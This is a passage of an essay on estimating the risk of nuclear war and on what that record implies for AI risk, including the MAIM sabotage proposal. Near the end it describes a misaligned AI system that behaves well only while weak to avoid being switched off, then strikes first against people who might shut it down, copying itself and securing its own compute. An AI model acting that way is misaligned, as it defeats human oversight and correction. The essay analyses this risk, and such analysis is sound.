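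Any estimate of *p* from the record depends on which values seemed plausible beforehand. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely at the start, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If an event has not happened in *n* trials, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that it happens on the next. After 81 years without nuclear war, that is 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent, for the coming year. The same reasoning gives a chance of 82/163, almost exactly even odds, of another 81 years without nuclear war.

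The uniform prior is pessimistic, since it implies a 50 per cent chance of war in the first year. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to risks near 0 and near 100 per cent, and lowers next year's estimate to 0.6 per cent. Switching priors therefore halves the estimate, and the record has no bearing on which prior to choose. The optimist in the toy calculation, who gave the causes of nuclear survival a 95 per cent chance of producing a good outcome, would need a yearly risk of about 0.06 per cent over a period as long as the nuclear age. Eighty-one years without nuclear war are compatible with a risk that low, but don't establish it.

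### Hellman's coin

Martin Hellman, an engineer and co-inventor of public-key cryptography, thinks we can learn more from the record than the number of years without nuclear war. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he compares each year to a coin toss, with heads for nuclear war. A long run of tails is less reassuring if one of the coins teetered on its edge before falling, as Hellman believes the coin for 1962 did.

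Hellman's example is Concorde. Until July 2000 nobody had died in a Concorde crash, so by its record it was the safest airliner. One crash made it statistically the most dangerous, because the fleet had made so few flights. In that crash a tyre burst on debris, pieces of the tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the plane down. Concorde's tyres had been failing at least ten times as often as those of other airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a tank. The first two steps had therefore happened before, and engineers could have seen the danger before anyone died.

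Hellman puts the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year, meaning anywhere from a third of 1 per cent to 3 per cent. This is the order of magnitude between two that Hellman rejects. Hellman considers 10 per cent too high because 66 years had passed without such a war since 1955, the year Hellman takes as the start of mutual deterrence. A tenth of 1 per cent seems too low because present policies could then continue for about a thousand years before a catastrophe became likely. At the historical rate, that period would include about fifteen crises like the Cuban missile crisis, and Hellman thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war.

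The argument here depends mostly on the lower bound, which depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. President Kennedy and his advisers disagreed about that. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100, and Douglas Dillon, another adviser, recalled thinking there was no real risk of one. With one such crisis in 66 years, Kennedy's odds imply a yearly risk of 0.5 to 0.8 per cent, and Bundy's about 0.015 per cent. Even Kennedy's highest figure is slightly below Hellman's 1 per cent, so lesser crises would have to account for the difference.

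Hellman can reply that Kennedy and Bundy knew too little. The Americans who wanted to invade Cuba did not know that Soviet forces there had battlefield nuclear weapons, which came out only in 1992. This is a good reason to distrust Bundy's figure, but the numbers Hellman suggests for single incidents are rough too. Hellman puts the chance that submarine B-59 would have fired its torpedo at 25 per cent because one of the two officers involved wanted to fire it, though the evidence for that is disputed. In 1999 a British general refused an American general's order that might have led to fighting with Russian troops at Pristina airport. Hellman's first estimate of the chance that the British general would have obeyed is 50 per cent, because one of the two generals favoured the action.

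Hellman also estimates that the worst month of the Cuban crisis accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955, although it made up only 0.13 per cent of the time. If so, the table above makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because most of the 81 years tested very little. The evidence comes mainly from one extremely dangerous crisis and some lesser ones. Avoiding nuclear war in one such crisis is weak evidence that the risk was low, since even a one-in-three chance of war would leave a two-in-three chance of avoiding it.

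### Near misses and the barriers that stopped them

Suppose there have been ten near misses, each with a 10 per cent chance of ending in war. The chance that all ten pass without war is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Survival at those odds would not be remarkable, so eighty years without nuclear war is consistent with the pessimistic view that all ten incidents were very dangerous.

Such high odds are harder to defend when the list of near misses is longer. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. If each had carried a 10 per cent risk, the world would have had less than one chance in 500 of avoiding war. For the chance of avoiding war to be even, the average risk has to be a little over 1 per cent. Pessimists can plausibly claim that there were many near misses or that each came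 very close to war, but it is difficult to claim both. The paper does not estimate a probability from its list, because experts disagree too much about how close each incident came.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the incidents were independent, which is doubtful. Several happened within a few days in October 1962, under two leaders who badly wanted to avoid a war. Others tested the same procedures and the same habits of distrust towards warning systems. In the extreme case, one unknown fact determines the outcome of every incident. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the safeguards are good enough to stop all ten, and a 10 per cent chance that they would fail at the first test. Each incident, considered alone, still carries a 10 per cent risk, but the chance of passing all ten is now 90 per cent instead of 35. Survival is then less surprising, and it is also less informative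 because the nine successes after the first add no evidence.

Nuclear scares may also not be independent of each other, because one can change how people handle the next. A scare may make leaders more careful, as the scares of 1983 seem to have done, or a run of harmless false alarms may make officers complacent.

In every near miss, something also stopped a war. If the barriers stop 99 incidents in 100 from becoming wars, there is a 90 per cent chance that ten incidents will pass without one, compared with 35 per cent if they stop only 90 in 100. Ten incidents without a war therefore favour the stronger barriers by 2.6 to 1. Someone who knew only that there had been no nuclear war, and then heard of ten false alarms, would learn that alarms are more common than they had thought and that the system can usually keep them from causing a war. Whether their estimate of the total risk should go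 up depends on which of these surprises them more.

Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, attributes much of the barriers' success to conservative engineering, including the decision to keep software out of critical functions. If that is right, the record is good evidence about command systems built that way and much weaker evidence about replacements that rely on software.

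### Fault trees and forecasts

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, made a more detailed calculation for a single route to war, in which the United States or Russia launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a disaster. In outline, four things have to happen:

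1. A sensor shows signs of a missile attack. Between 1977 and 1983 this set off between 43 and 255 formal reviews a year in the United States.
2. A second kind of sensor seems to confirm the attack. This led to a higher-level conference twice a year in three of those seven years, and never in the other four.
3. Officers take the warning seriously enough to bring in the country's leader. No American case is known. Barrett and colleagues count one in Russia, when a Norwegian research rocket caused an alarm in 1995.
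4. The leader orders a launch before anyone has established that the alarm is false. This has never happened.

In the model, an alarm during a crisis can skip the second step if officers can't resolve it in time. The estimated risk has a median of 0.9 per cent a year and a mean of 2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. If no leader would launch on a false alarm in calm times, the median falls to 0.3 per cent and the mean to 1 per cent.

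A range that wide fairly reflects the uncertainty, and it depends heavily on the prior. For steps that have never failed, Barrett and colleagues used the same uniform prior as Laplace. Applied to the one Russian case, that prior gives a one-in-three chance of a launch at the next such warning. This figure reflects how little anyone has observed more than anything known about leaders. The prior also means that reducing the number of past false alarms in the model lowers the estimated risk by less than one would expect, because each alarm that officers stopped was evidence that they stop alarms.

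Other assumptions push the estimate up or down. The model treats Soviet and Russian procedures as roughly the same as American ones, but by Podvig's account the Soviet Union planned to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating, so the model overstates the Soviet side of the risk during the Cold War. It also leaves out deliberate attacks, other nuclear states and some ways the system could fail, which lowers the estimate. Its rough agreement with Hellman's 1 per cent is weaker support than it looks, because Barrett and colleagues took their estimate of crisis frequency from Hellman's earlier work. When they checked the model against history, they found that 37 years without nuclear war could exclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only risks above 8 per cent a year, a limit that falls to 3.6 per cent for 81 years.

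Governments don't seem to have a better unpublished estimate. RAND, an American research organisation, found that the United States does not appear to consistently use any method to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

Most of the newer estimates come from surveys. Open Nuclear Network (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The median participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires. The median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. These are about 0.25 and 0.05 per cent a year. Both are well below Hellman's figure, though they exclude nuclear wars that kill fewer than ten million people. Only the superforecasters' figure is low enough for the optimist who wants 95 per cent.

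Forecasts made during a crisis are much higher. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely (2023)*, a paper about AI timelines, lists several from the autumn of 2022, when many people feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. In early October the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of that within a year at 16 per cent. Six weeks later the company Good Judgment put it at 5 per cent. The physicist Max Tegmark gave a 17 per cent chance of imminent global nuclear war. None of these things happened, but a year without nuclear use favours the 5 per cent forecast over the 16 per cent one by only about 1.1 to 1. Bunn reports that American agencies saw a 50 per cent chance of Russian nuclear use if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Ukraine's forces stopped well short of Crimea, so the absence of nuclear use is almost no evidence about whether the agencies were right.

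*Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* concludes that assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. The serious numerical estimates above span a narrower range but still differ by a factor of forty. An annual risk of 0.05 per cent implies a 4 per cent chance of war over 81 years, while an annual risk of 2 per cent implies an 81 per cent chance.

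### The anthropic shadow

Some pessimists think the clean record is worth even less than this. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count the years, so anyone alive to check would find a clean record, however great the danger had been. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because people can only observe worlds in which they survived.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) named this effect as it applies to past catastrophes. The paper is mainly about natural ones, and its example is a volcanic eruption that humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving. Suppose such an eruption has a 50 per cent chance of occurring in a given period. Out of 100 possible histories, 50 have no eruption and 50 have one, but people survive in only five of the 50 with an eruption. Observers therefore exist in 55 histories, of which five, or 9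 per cent, contain an eruption. The true chance is 5.5 times what observers would estimate from their records. As the chance of surviving approaches zero, the error grows without limit, and the paper concludes that people should place "no confidence" in estimates from history for events certain to cause extinction.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Thomas accepts the arithmetic but argues that it doesn't settle what the chance of an eruption is. Someone who already knows that the chance is 50 per cent should expect to find few eruptions in the past, but someone trying to estimate the chance must also count humanity's survival as evidence. If the chance of an eruption were 50 per cent per period, humanity would have about a six in a million chance of surviving twenty periods. If it were 9 per cent, humanity would have an 18 in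 100 chance. Long survival is therefore strong evidence for the lower rate, and Thomas shows that this cancels the bias.

Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who has studied the Earth's history. Her existence does not depend on what happens on Earth, so she can treat the Earth's long survival as a sign that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows all the same facts. The only important thing he knows that she doesn't is that he is Jack, which has no bearing on volcanoes. What Jack should believe depends on the evidence he has, so it doesn't matter that he could never have observed a fatal eruption.

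This seems right, though it depends on a disputed question about how people should reason from the fact that they exist at all. The answer makes a large difference, as a nuclear example shows. Suppose two worlds are equally likely beforehand: a safe one, where the risk of nuclear war is 0.1 per cent a year, and a risky one, where it is 2 per cent. The chance of 81 years without nuclear war is 92 per cent in the safe world and 19 per cent in the risky one, so such a record favours the safe world by 4.7 to 1.

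To get a shadow, one has to make the world much bigger. Let it contain a thousand civilisations like ours, all facing the same yearly risk, and suppose that a nuclear war leaves half of a civilisation's people alive. In the safe world 922 civilisations have a clean record and 78 have had a war. About 96 per cent of the people now living there see a clean record. In the risky world only 195 civilisations have escaped, but the other 805 have lost half their people, so the share who see a clean record is 33 per cent. Someone who reasons as if they were a random observer within their own world compares 96 with 33, and the odds for the safe world fall to 2.9 to 1. The more people a war kills, the further they fall:

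| Share of people left after a nuclear war | Odds for the safe world | Resulting risk for next year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.7 to 1 | 0.43% |
| Nine in ten | 4.4 to 1 | 0.45% |
| Half | 2.9 to 1 | 0.58% |
| One in ten | 1.4 to 1 | 0.89% |
| None | 1 to 1 | 1.05% |

Philosophers call this way of reasoning the self-sampling assumption. Its main rival, the self-indication assumption, also gives more weight to worlds that contain more observers. If wars leave half of a civilisation's population alive, the safe world has as many people as 961 full civilisations, and the risky world has as many as 597. A person's own existence then favours the safe world by 1.6 to 1, and multiplying 2.9 by 1.6 brings the odds back to 4.7. The same happens in every row of the table. The self-indication assumption has awkward consequences of its own, since it favours a universe with many observers over one with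 few before considering any astronomical evidence.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that even on the self-sampling assumption, the argument for the shadow works only if there are very many inhabited planets and one counts oneself among exactly the right group of observers. With a single civilisation and some survivors, everyone now alive sees the same record, and the odds stay at 4.7 to 1. Counting the dead, about fourteen for each person alive today, also brings the odds in the half-survivors case back up to 4.6 to 1. A commenter on *SSA rejects anthropic shadow too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worked out how to produce the effect but agreed that the choice of group it needs is "very strange", and did not accept the argument either.

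*Nuclear Fine-Tuning* nevertheless applies the argument to nuclear war, reasoning that even a war with survivors would leave fewer people to observe its aftermath. That is correct, but the effect is small. Most nuclear wars would leave survivors, and many would leave most of humanity alive, so the upper rows of the table are the relevant ones. In those rows, granting pessimists every assumption they need raises next year's risk from 0.43 per cent to at most 0.58 per cent, a smaller change than replacing Laplace's prior with the Jeffreys prior would make. A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post that urges readers to take no comfort from past survival, similarly objected that, as far as anyone can tell, the past contains few if any near misses for total extinction.

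The anthropic shadow would be strongest for a danger that leaves no survivors, which is what pessimists fear from AI, but there is no long record of living with superintelligence for it to distort. Applying it to nuclear weapons also fits poorly with another of the pessimists' replies. Yudkowsky and Soares say that one difference from AI is that most realistic nuclear wars would leave people to rebuild, and the more survivors there are, the weaker the shadow becomes. Pessimists have a stronger argument in simple arithmetic, since a risk of 1 per cent a year would still have produced eighty years without nuclear war nearly half the time.

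## Apart from luck, why has there been no nuclear war?

The number of years without nuclear war puts a rough limit on the risk, but it does not explain why there has been no war. The causes matter here because only those that also apply to AI can help humanity survive it. Scholars have proposed four main causes besides luck: leaders feared retaliation, they came to see nuclear weapons as unusable, the great powers did not want another world war anyway, and governments worked to prevent nuclear war. More than one of these explanations can be true.

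### Fear of retaliation

According to deterrence theory, a state will not launch a nuclear attack if enough of its victim's weapons would survive to devastate it in return. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on the race to build advanced AI, gives a simple version of the standard model. With probability π a surprise attack disarms the enemy and wins a prize worth *V*. Otherwise retaliation costs the attacker *D*. The attack itself costs *I* either way. Attacking then pays only if

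*V* > (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π.

Suppose that *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10. If the attack has a 90 per cent chance of disarming the enemy, the prize has to be worth more than 122. If the chance is 10 per cent, it has to be worth more than 9,100. Making retaliation twice as destructive at most doubles the threshold, so the threshold depends most on whether the victim's weapons survive. This is why both superpowers put missiles on submarines, which are very hard to find.

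The evidence for deterrence is fairly good. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a full-scale war, although several have had reason to. India and Pakistan fought large wars in 1965 and 1971. They fought again at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and that war stayed small. Nuclear weapons have been less effective at preventing limited attacks. In 1982 Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons, seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain.

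Deterrence theory also has a well-known gap. If carrying out a nuclear threat would be suicide, a rational leader would not do it, and a rational opponent would not believe it. The economist Thomas Schelling answered that a leader can still credibly threaten to raise the risk of disaster. He compared the two sides to climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. A threat to jump would not be credible, but a climber can frighten the other by dancing on loose gravel, where he might slip and pull them both over. Kennedy's blockade of Cuba pressured the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in this way, by raising the chance that both sides would lose control of events.

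Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, think Schelling overlooked the people who make the decisions. Even after an accident or a false alarm, somebody still has to choose to escalate, and a humiliated or furious leader may do so against all reason. They argue that this possibility makes nuclear threats believable. If they are right, luck and deterrence are not really rival explanations. Deterrence in a crisis works by exposing both sides to some chance of disaster, so its long success is partly luck.

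### The nuclear taboo

Fear of retaliation explains less when the opponent had no bomb. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to the norm, which emerged after Hiroshima, that civilised states do not use nuclear weapons first.

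Some of the best evidence for the norm against using nuclear weapons comes from people it constrained. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on using atomic weapons, but they failed. In 1968 the American commander in Vietnam, William Westmoreland, began planning for the possible use of nuclear weapons near the besieged base of Khe Sanh, and Washington made him stop.

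The main objection is that nuclear weapons were seldom much use. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, had his staff study nuclear options. They found that seriously damaging a single Iraqi division spread out in the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Leaders who reject a weapon because it would not work don't need a taboo to stop them. The public may not feel the taboo very strongly either. In a survey by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, a majority of Americans asked about an imaginary war with Iran approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Tannenwald can reply that leaders make the decision, and that the documents show several of them felt constrained. The taboo was probably real, but it had few hard tests because a nuclear attack would rarely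 have clearly won a war.

### Did anyone want a third world war?

Mueller's *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) is more radical than the essay about failed forecasts. Mueller argued that the peace between the great powers would probably have held without the bomb. The Second World War had shown the survivors how destructive such a war would be. The two strongest states had won it and were fairly content with the result. Soviet doctrine was that communism would spread through revolution and subversion, and it did not call for an invasion of the West. Nuclear weapons made war look worse, but it already looked bad enough to deter both sides. Mueller compared this to the difference between jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and jumping from a fifth-floor one, when hardly anyone content with life would do either.

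Mueller's thesis easily explains why the Cold War ended while both arsenals were still enormous, which deterrence theory has trouble explaining. Mueller's 2026 essay lists what the two sides settled peacefully: the Soviet occupation of eastern Europe, the division of Germany, the arms race and the contest of ideologies. Deterrence can explain why neither side attacked, but not why one of them gave up so much.

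The Second World War is an obvious difficulty for Mueller's thesis, because Europeans remembered the First World War with horror and still fought a worse one twenty years later. Mueller answers that almost nobody wanted that war and that it took Hitler to bring it about. He may be right, but this makes the thesis less comforting, because a peace that depends on nobody wanting war can end with one unusual leader. The political scientist Robert Jervis, replying to the 1988 article, objected that it is harder to be optimistic about the outcome of a nuclear war. Leaders before 1945 could hope to win quickly and keep their own country intact, but in a nuclear war both sides could expect to lose everything within hours.

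Historical evidence cannot settle the argument between Mueller and the deterrence theorists, because nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons. Mueller's explanation is the least useful of the four to an optimist about AI. He argues that the major powers avoided war because they did not want one, but governments and companies badly want advanced AI.

### Hotlines, locks and treaties

Governments also took precautions, often soon after a scare. During the Cuban missile crisis, diplomatic messages took hours to arrive, and Moscow broadcast its final offer over the radio to save time. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line the following summer. In June 1962, Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe after members of Congress had found some of them guarded by a single American soldier. The United States stopped flying bombers on constant airborne alert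 in 1968, after two had crashed with hydrogen bombs on board, one in Spain and one in Greenland.

Some precautions existed mainly on paper. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, maintained that for years the Air Force had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to a row of zeros, which the Air Force denied. Most of these measures also came after the crisis that had frightened people, so they cannot explain how the world got through it. It is also hard to credit treaties with preventing war, because states tend to sign them when relations are already improving. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports a similar argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other.

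New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. That left the two countries without such a limit for the first time in decades, according to *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast episode by Lewis and Stein (2026). The episode also mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How America's 'best' became the enemy of the good") that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits. Washington had wanted a better agreement that included China, and the two sides were not talking. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

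On 19 November Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, traced the 41-year-old sentence about nuclear war to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who followed it with a series of real agreements.

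If treaties did much to keep the peace, the world has been more dangerous since February. Ten months without a war is far too short a time to tell whether it has. Deterrence theorists have less reason to worry because both sides can still retaliate, though without inspections each side knows less about the other's weapons.

### False alarms and heeded warnings

Mueller's list of failed forecasts does not show that the forecasters' fear was unfounded if leaders took precautions because they shared it. Similarly, a doctor's warning about smoking was not wrong just because the patient quit and lived to ninety.

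Without some limit, though, anyone who predicts a disaster could use this defence to avoid ever being proved wrong. If the disaster didn't happen, they could say that their warning prevented it. What evidence would distinguish a false alarm from a warning that people heeded?

Places where people ignored a warning can help show whether it was sound. Before the year 2000, governments and firms spent enormous sums to stop computers from misreading the new date. Some countries that had done much less, such as Italy, had few problems, which suggests that much of the alarm was exaggerated, although these countries also benefited from software that others had fixed. The warning was also sound if the danger did arise and the precaution stopped it.

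There is good evidence of this second kind for accidental explosions. In the 1950s American weapons designers worried that a fire or a crash might set off the conventional explosive in a bomb at a single point and start a nuclear reaction. They ran tests in the Nevada desert, found that one design did give a small nuclear yield, and changed their designs. In the crashes in Spain and Greenland, the conventional explosives in several hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but the design changes helped prevent a nuclear explosion.

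The evidence that fear prevented nuclear war itself is weaker. Leaders were certainly afraid, and they acted on that fear by setting up the hotline. But nobody can point to a war that the hotline prevented, or compare what happened with a history in which leaders weren't afraid.

Mueller's strong answer is that the world did not heed the most famous warnings. Morgenthau thought the international system was too unstable to last and would lead to the war he predicted, but Mueller replies that the system turned out to be quite stable. *The Fate of the Earth* urged the abolition of nuclear weapons, which did not happen, although a defender of the book could say that the world took half its advice by scrapping most warheads.

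The warnings that did some good were mostly narrower. They came from weapons engineers, accident investigators and officials who had just been through a crisis, and each was about a fault that someone could fix. Mueller is right that the grand predictions have a poor record, but their failure doesn't show that there was little to fear.

Fear of nuclear war made leaders careful, but fear of the enemy made them build more weapons and keep them on higher alert. In the late 1950s Americans were alarmed because they wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, and their government built far more missiles than the Soviet Union had. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), Mueller included the 2003 invasion of Iraq among the harms of nuclear alarm. Similarly, some people fear AI and want to slow its development, while others fear that China will develop advanced AI first and want to speed up.

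Suppose that fear of nuclear war did help prevent it, and that the yearly risk is 0.2 per cent when leaders are frightened and 2 per cent when they are relaxed. Frightened leaders would have an 85 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for 81 years. If they succeeded and their successors took this as proof that they could relax, the chance of avoiding it for the next 81 years would fall to 19 per cent. The earlier record would be a poor guide to the successors' risk because it came from leaders who behaved differently.

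If fear helped humanity survive nuclear weapons, then citing that survival as a reason for calm about AI reduces the fear that could help us survive AI too. An optimist could make the more modest claim that people usually become frightened in time and will do so again. That claim is reasonable, but it depends on other people worrying, so it can't also be a reason to tell them to stop.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

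Could deterrence keep the peace in a race to superintelligence? Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that it could. They called their scheme mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It is meant to work like this:

1. One state gets close to superintelligence. Its rivals are in danger whether it succeeds or fails, since it might dominate them if it controls the system, and everyone is at risk if it does not.
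2. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project, and they have the means. They can spy on it, corrupt its training runs by cyberattack or, in the last resort, bomb its data centres, which are too big and too hot to hide easily.
3. The leading state expects this and sees little point in a dash for superintelligence.
4. Its rivals are in the same position, so nobody makes the dash.
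5. The states then make the arrangement safer. They tell each other what would provoke sabotage, agree on a ladder of milder and harsher responses, leave their data centres exposed and eventually allow inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, present MAIM as a way to gain some years until states can find something more stable. They also grant that it differs from nuclear deterrence in an important way, because Cold War states threatened to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM states threaten to strike first. Michael Mazarr, a defence analyst at RAND, thinks this reverses the Cold War's logic. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that peace held because neither side could gain by striking first.

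The nearest nuclear precedent is therefore the preventive attack on another country's weapons programme. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's programme before its first test, but decided against it. None of these target countries had nuclear weapons at the time, whereas the two leaders in AI, the United States and China, both have them now.

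Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that the proposal has no clear red line. Everyone can tell when a nuclear attack has begun, but AI improves a little at a time, and no single step seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line where AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. They add that a line need not be precise to deter an attack. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

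The suggested line is better than none, but states could easily cross it without noticing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI agents already do a crucial part of AI engineering. A rival would have to decide at what point between that and full automation the line had been crossed.

It would also have to know what was going on inside another country's laboratories. Satellites can see data centres but not the abilities of the systems running in them, which even the developers often misjudge. Security measures that stop thieves from stealing a model also stop rivals from seeing how advanced it is, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) recognises. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to find out and react. If it took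 weeks, the scheme would probably fail.

Another weakness is that the penalty is small. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the idea that deterrence means attaching a cost to an action. But a state whose project is sabotaged loses only the project, which it would also lose by stopping voluntarily. In the formula for a nuclear attack, let π now be the chance that a dash for superintelligence succeeds, and *D* the extra loss if it fails. With a 10 per cent chance of success and *I* at 10, the prize had to exceed 9,100 when *D* was 1,000, but it only has to exceed 100 when *D* is zero. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow a determined state down and force it to spend money on protection. This is true, but it is a much smaller claim than that the threat would deter the state.

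Sabotage that led to war would make *D* large again, but the risk of war would also frighten the saboteur. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research, although either might take the risk if it saw the other's AI improving at a runaway pace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM works only if the important people on both sides already believe in it. At present, many of them probably think of superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues observe that this makes a preventive war less likely but carelessness about the technology more likely.

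Much of this depends on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, unevenly across different fields, so no state would face a single moment when it had to strike or submit. Mazarr proposes that the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each make its own society harder to hurt. MAIM is unnecessary if Mazarr is right about the pace. Otherwise it is needed, but it may well not work.

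Even if threats of sabotage worked, they would deter only governments and companies. That is their purpose, and a government that held back for fear of sabotage would also lower the risk of misalignment. But once a misaligned system was out of its developers' control, threatening the state that built it would achieve nothing. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that anyone could deter the system, because sanctions, lawsuits and even bombs may have little effect on a system that can copy itself and secure its own computing power.

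Deterrence might work on an AI system with aims, because it would have something to lose. A system that was still weak might behave well to avoid being switched off. But deterrence also requires being able to retaliate after the other side strikes first, and humans might not be able to do that against a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues describe how the threat of a shutdown could then backfire. People who feared losing control would want to shut the system down early, and the system, expecting this, would have a reason to act before they did, even if both sides would have preferred to cooperate.

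## Was there more room for error with nuclear weapons than with AI?

If deterrence had failed during the Cold War, hundreds of millions of people would probably have died, but almost certainly not everyone. Pessimists think a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone, leaving no one to learn from the mistake. If they are right, the nuclear age was not a test of whether humanity can survive a technology able to end it, because humanity could have failed badly and still had a future.

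### How many people would survive a nuclear war?

Hunger could kill far more people than the bombs. According to the theory of nuclear winter, burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and the soot would dim sunlight around the world for years. In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated how many people would be left without food:

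| Warheads on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first three rows are wars between India and Pakistan, which together have roughly 350 warheads today. The last row is a war in which Russia fights the United States and its allies, and China is also hit. That war cools farming regions by almost 15°C and cuts world crop production by about 90 per cent.

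These figures depend heavily on what people do after the war. The modellers assumed that all international trade in food stops, that stored food runs out in the first year, and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops. They also assumed that each country feeds as many people as it can and gives the rest nothing. If people shared food equally around the world, wasted none and ate all the crops now fed to animals, there would be enough for everyone even in the third row. On the other hand, the modellers left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser and damage from radioactive fallout. They also left out changes in ultraviolet light, but those matter less. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) puts the extra skin cancer deaths after the smallest of these wars at no more than 75,000 over a century.

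The main scientific dispute is about the soot. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, simulated the fires after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay too low to cool the climate much. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) attributes the difference between this result and predictions of greater cooling to different assumptions about how much soot the fires produce and what kind of fires they are. The Los Alamos team simulated dry plumes, and other modellers have since found that moisture carries smoke much higher. This is a serious problem for the Los Alamos result, provided that firestorms form.

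The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review that the US Congress asked for. The committee did no modelling of its own and mostly declined to say which side was right. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to the harvests. Its largest scenario involves 2,000 warheads, less than half the 4,400 in the table, because the committee assumed that states would keep about half of their stockpiles in reserve.

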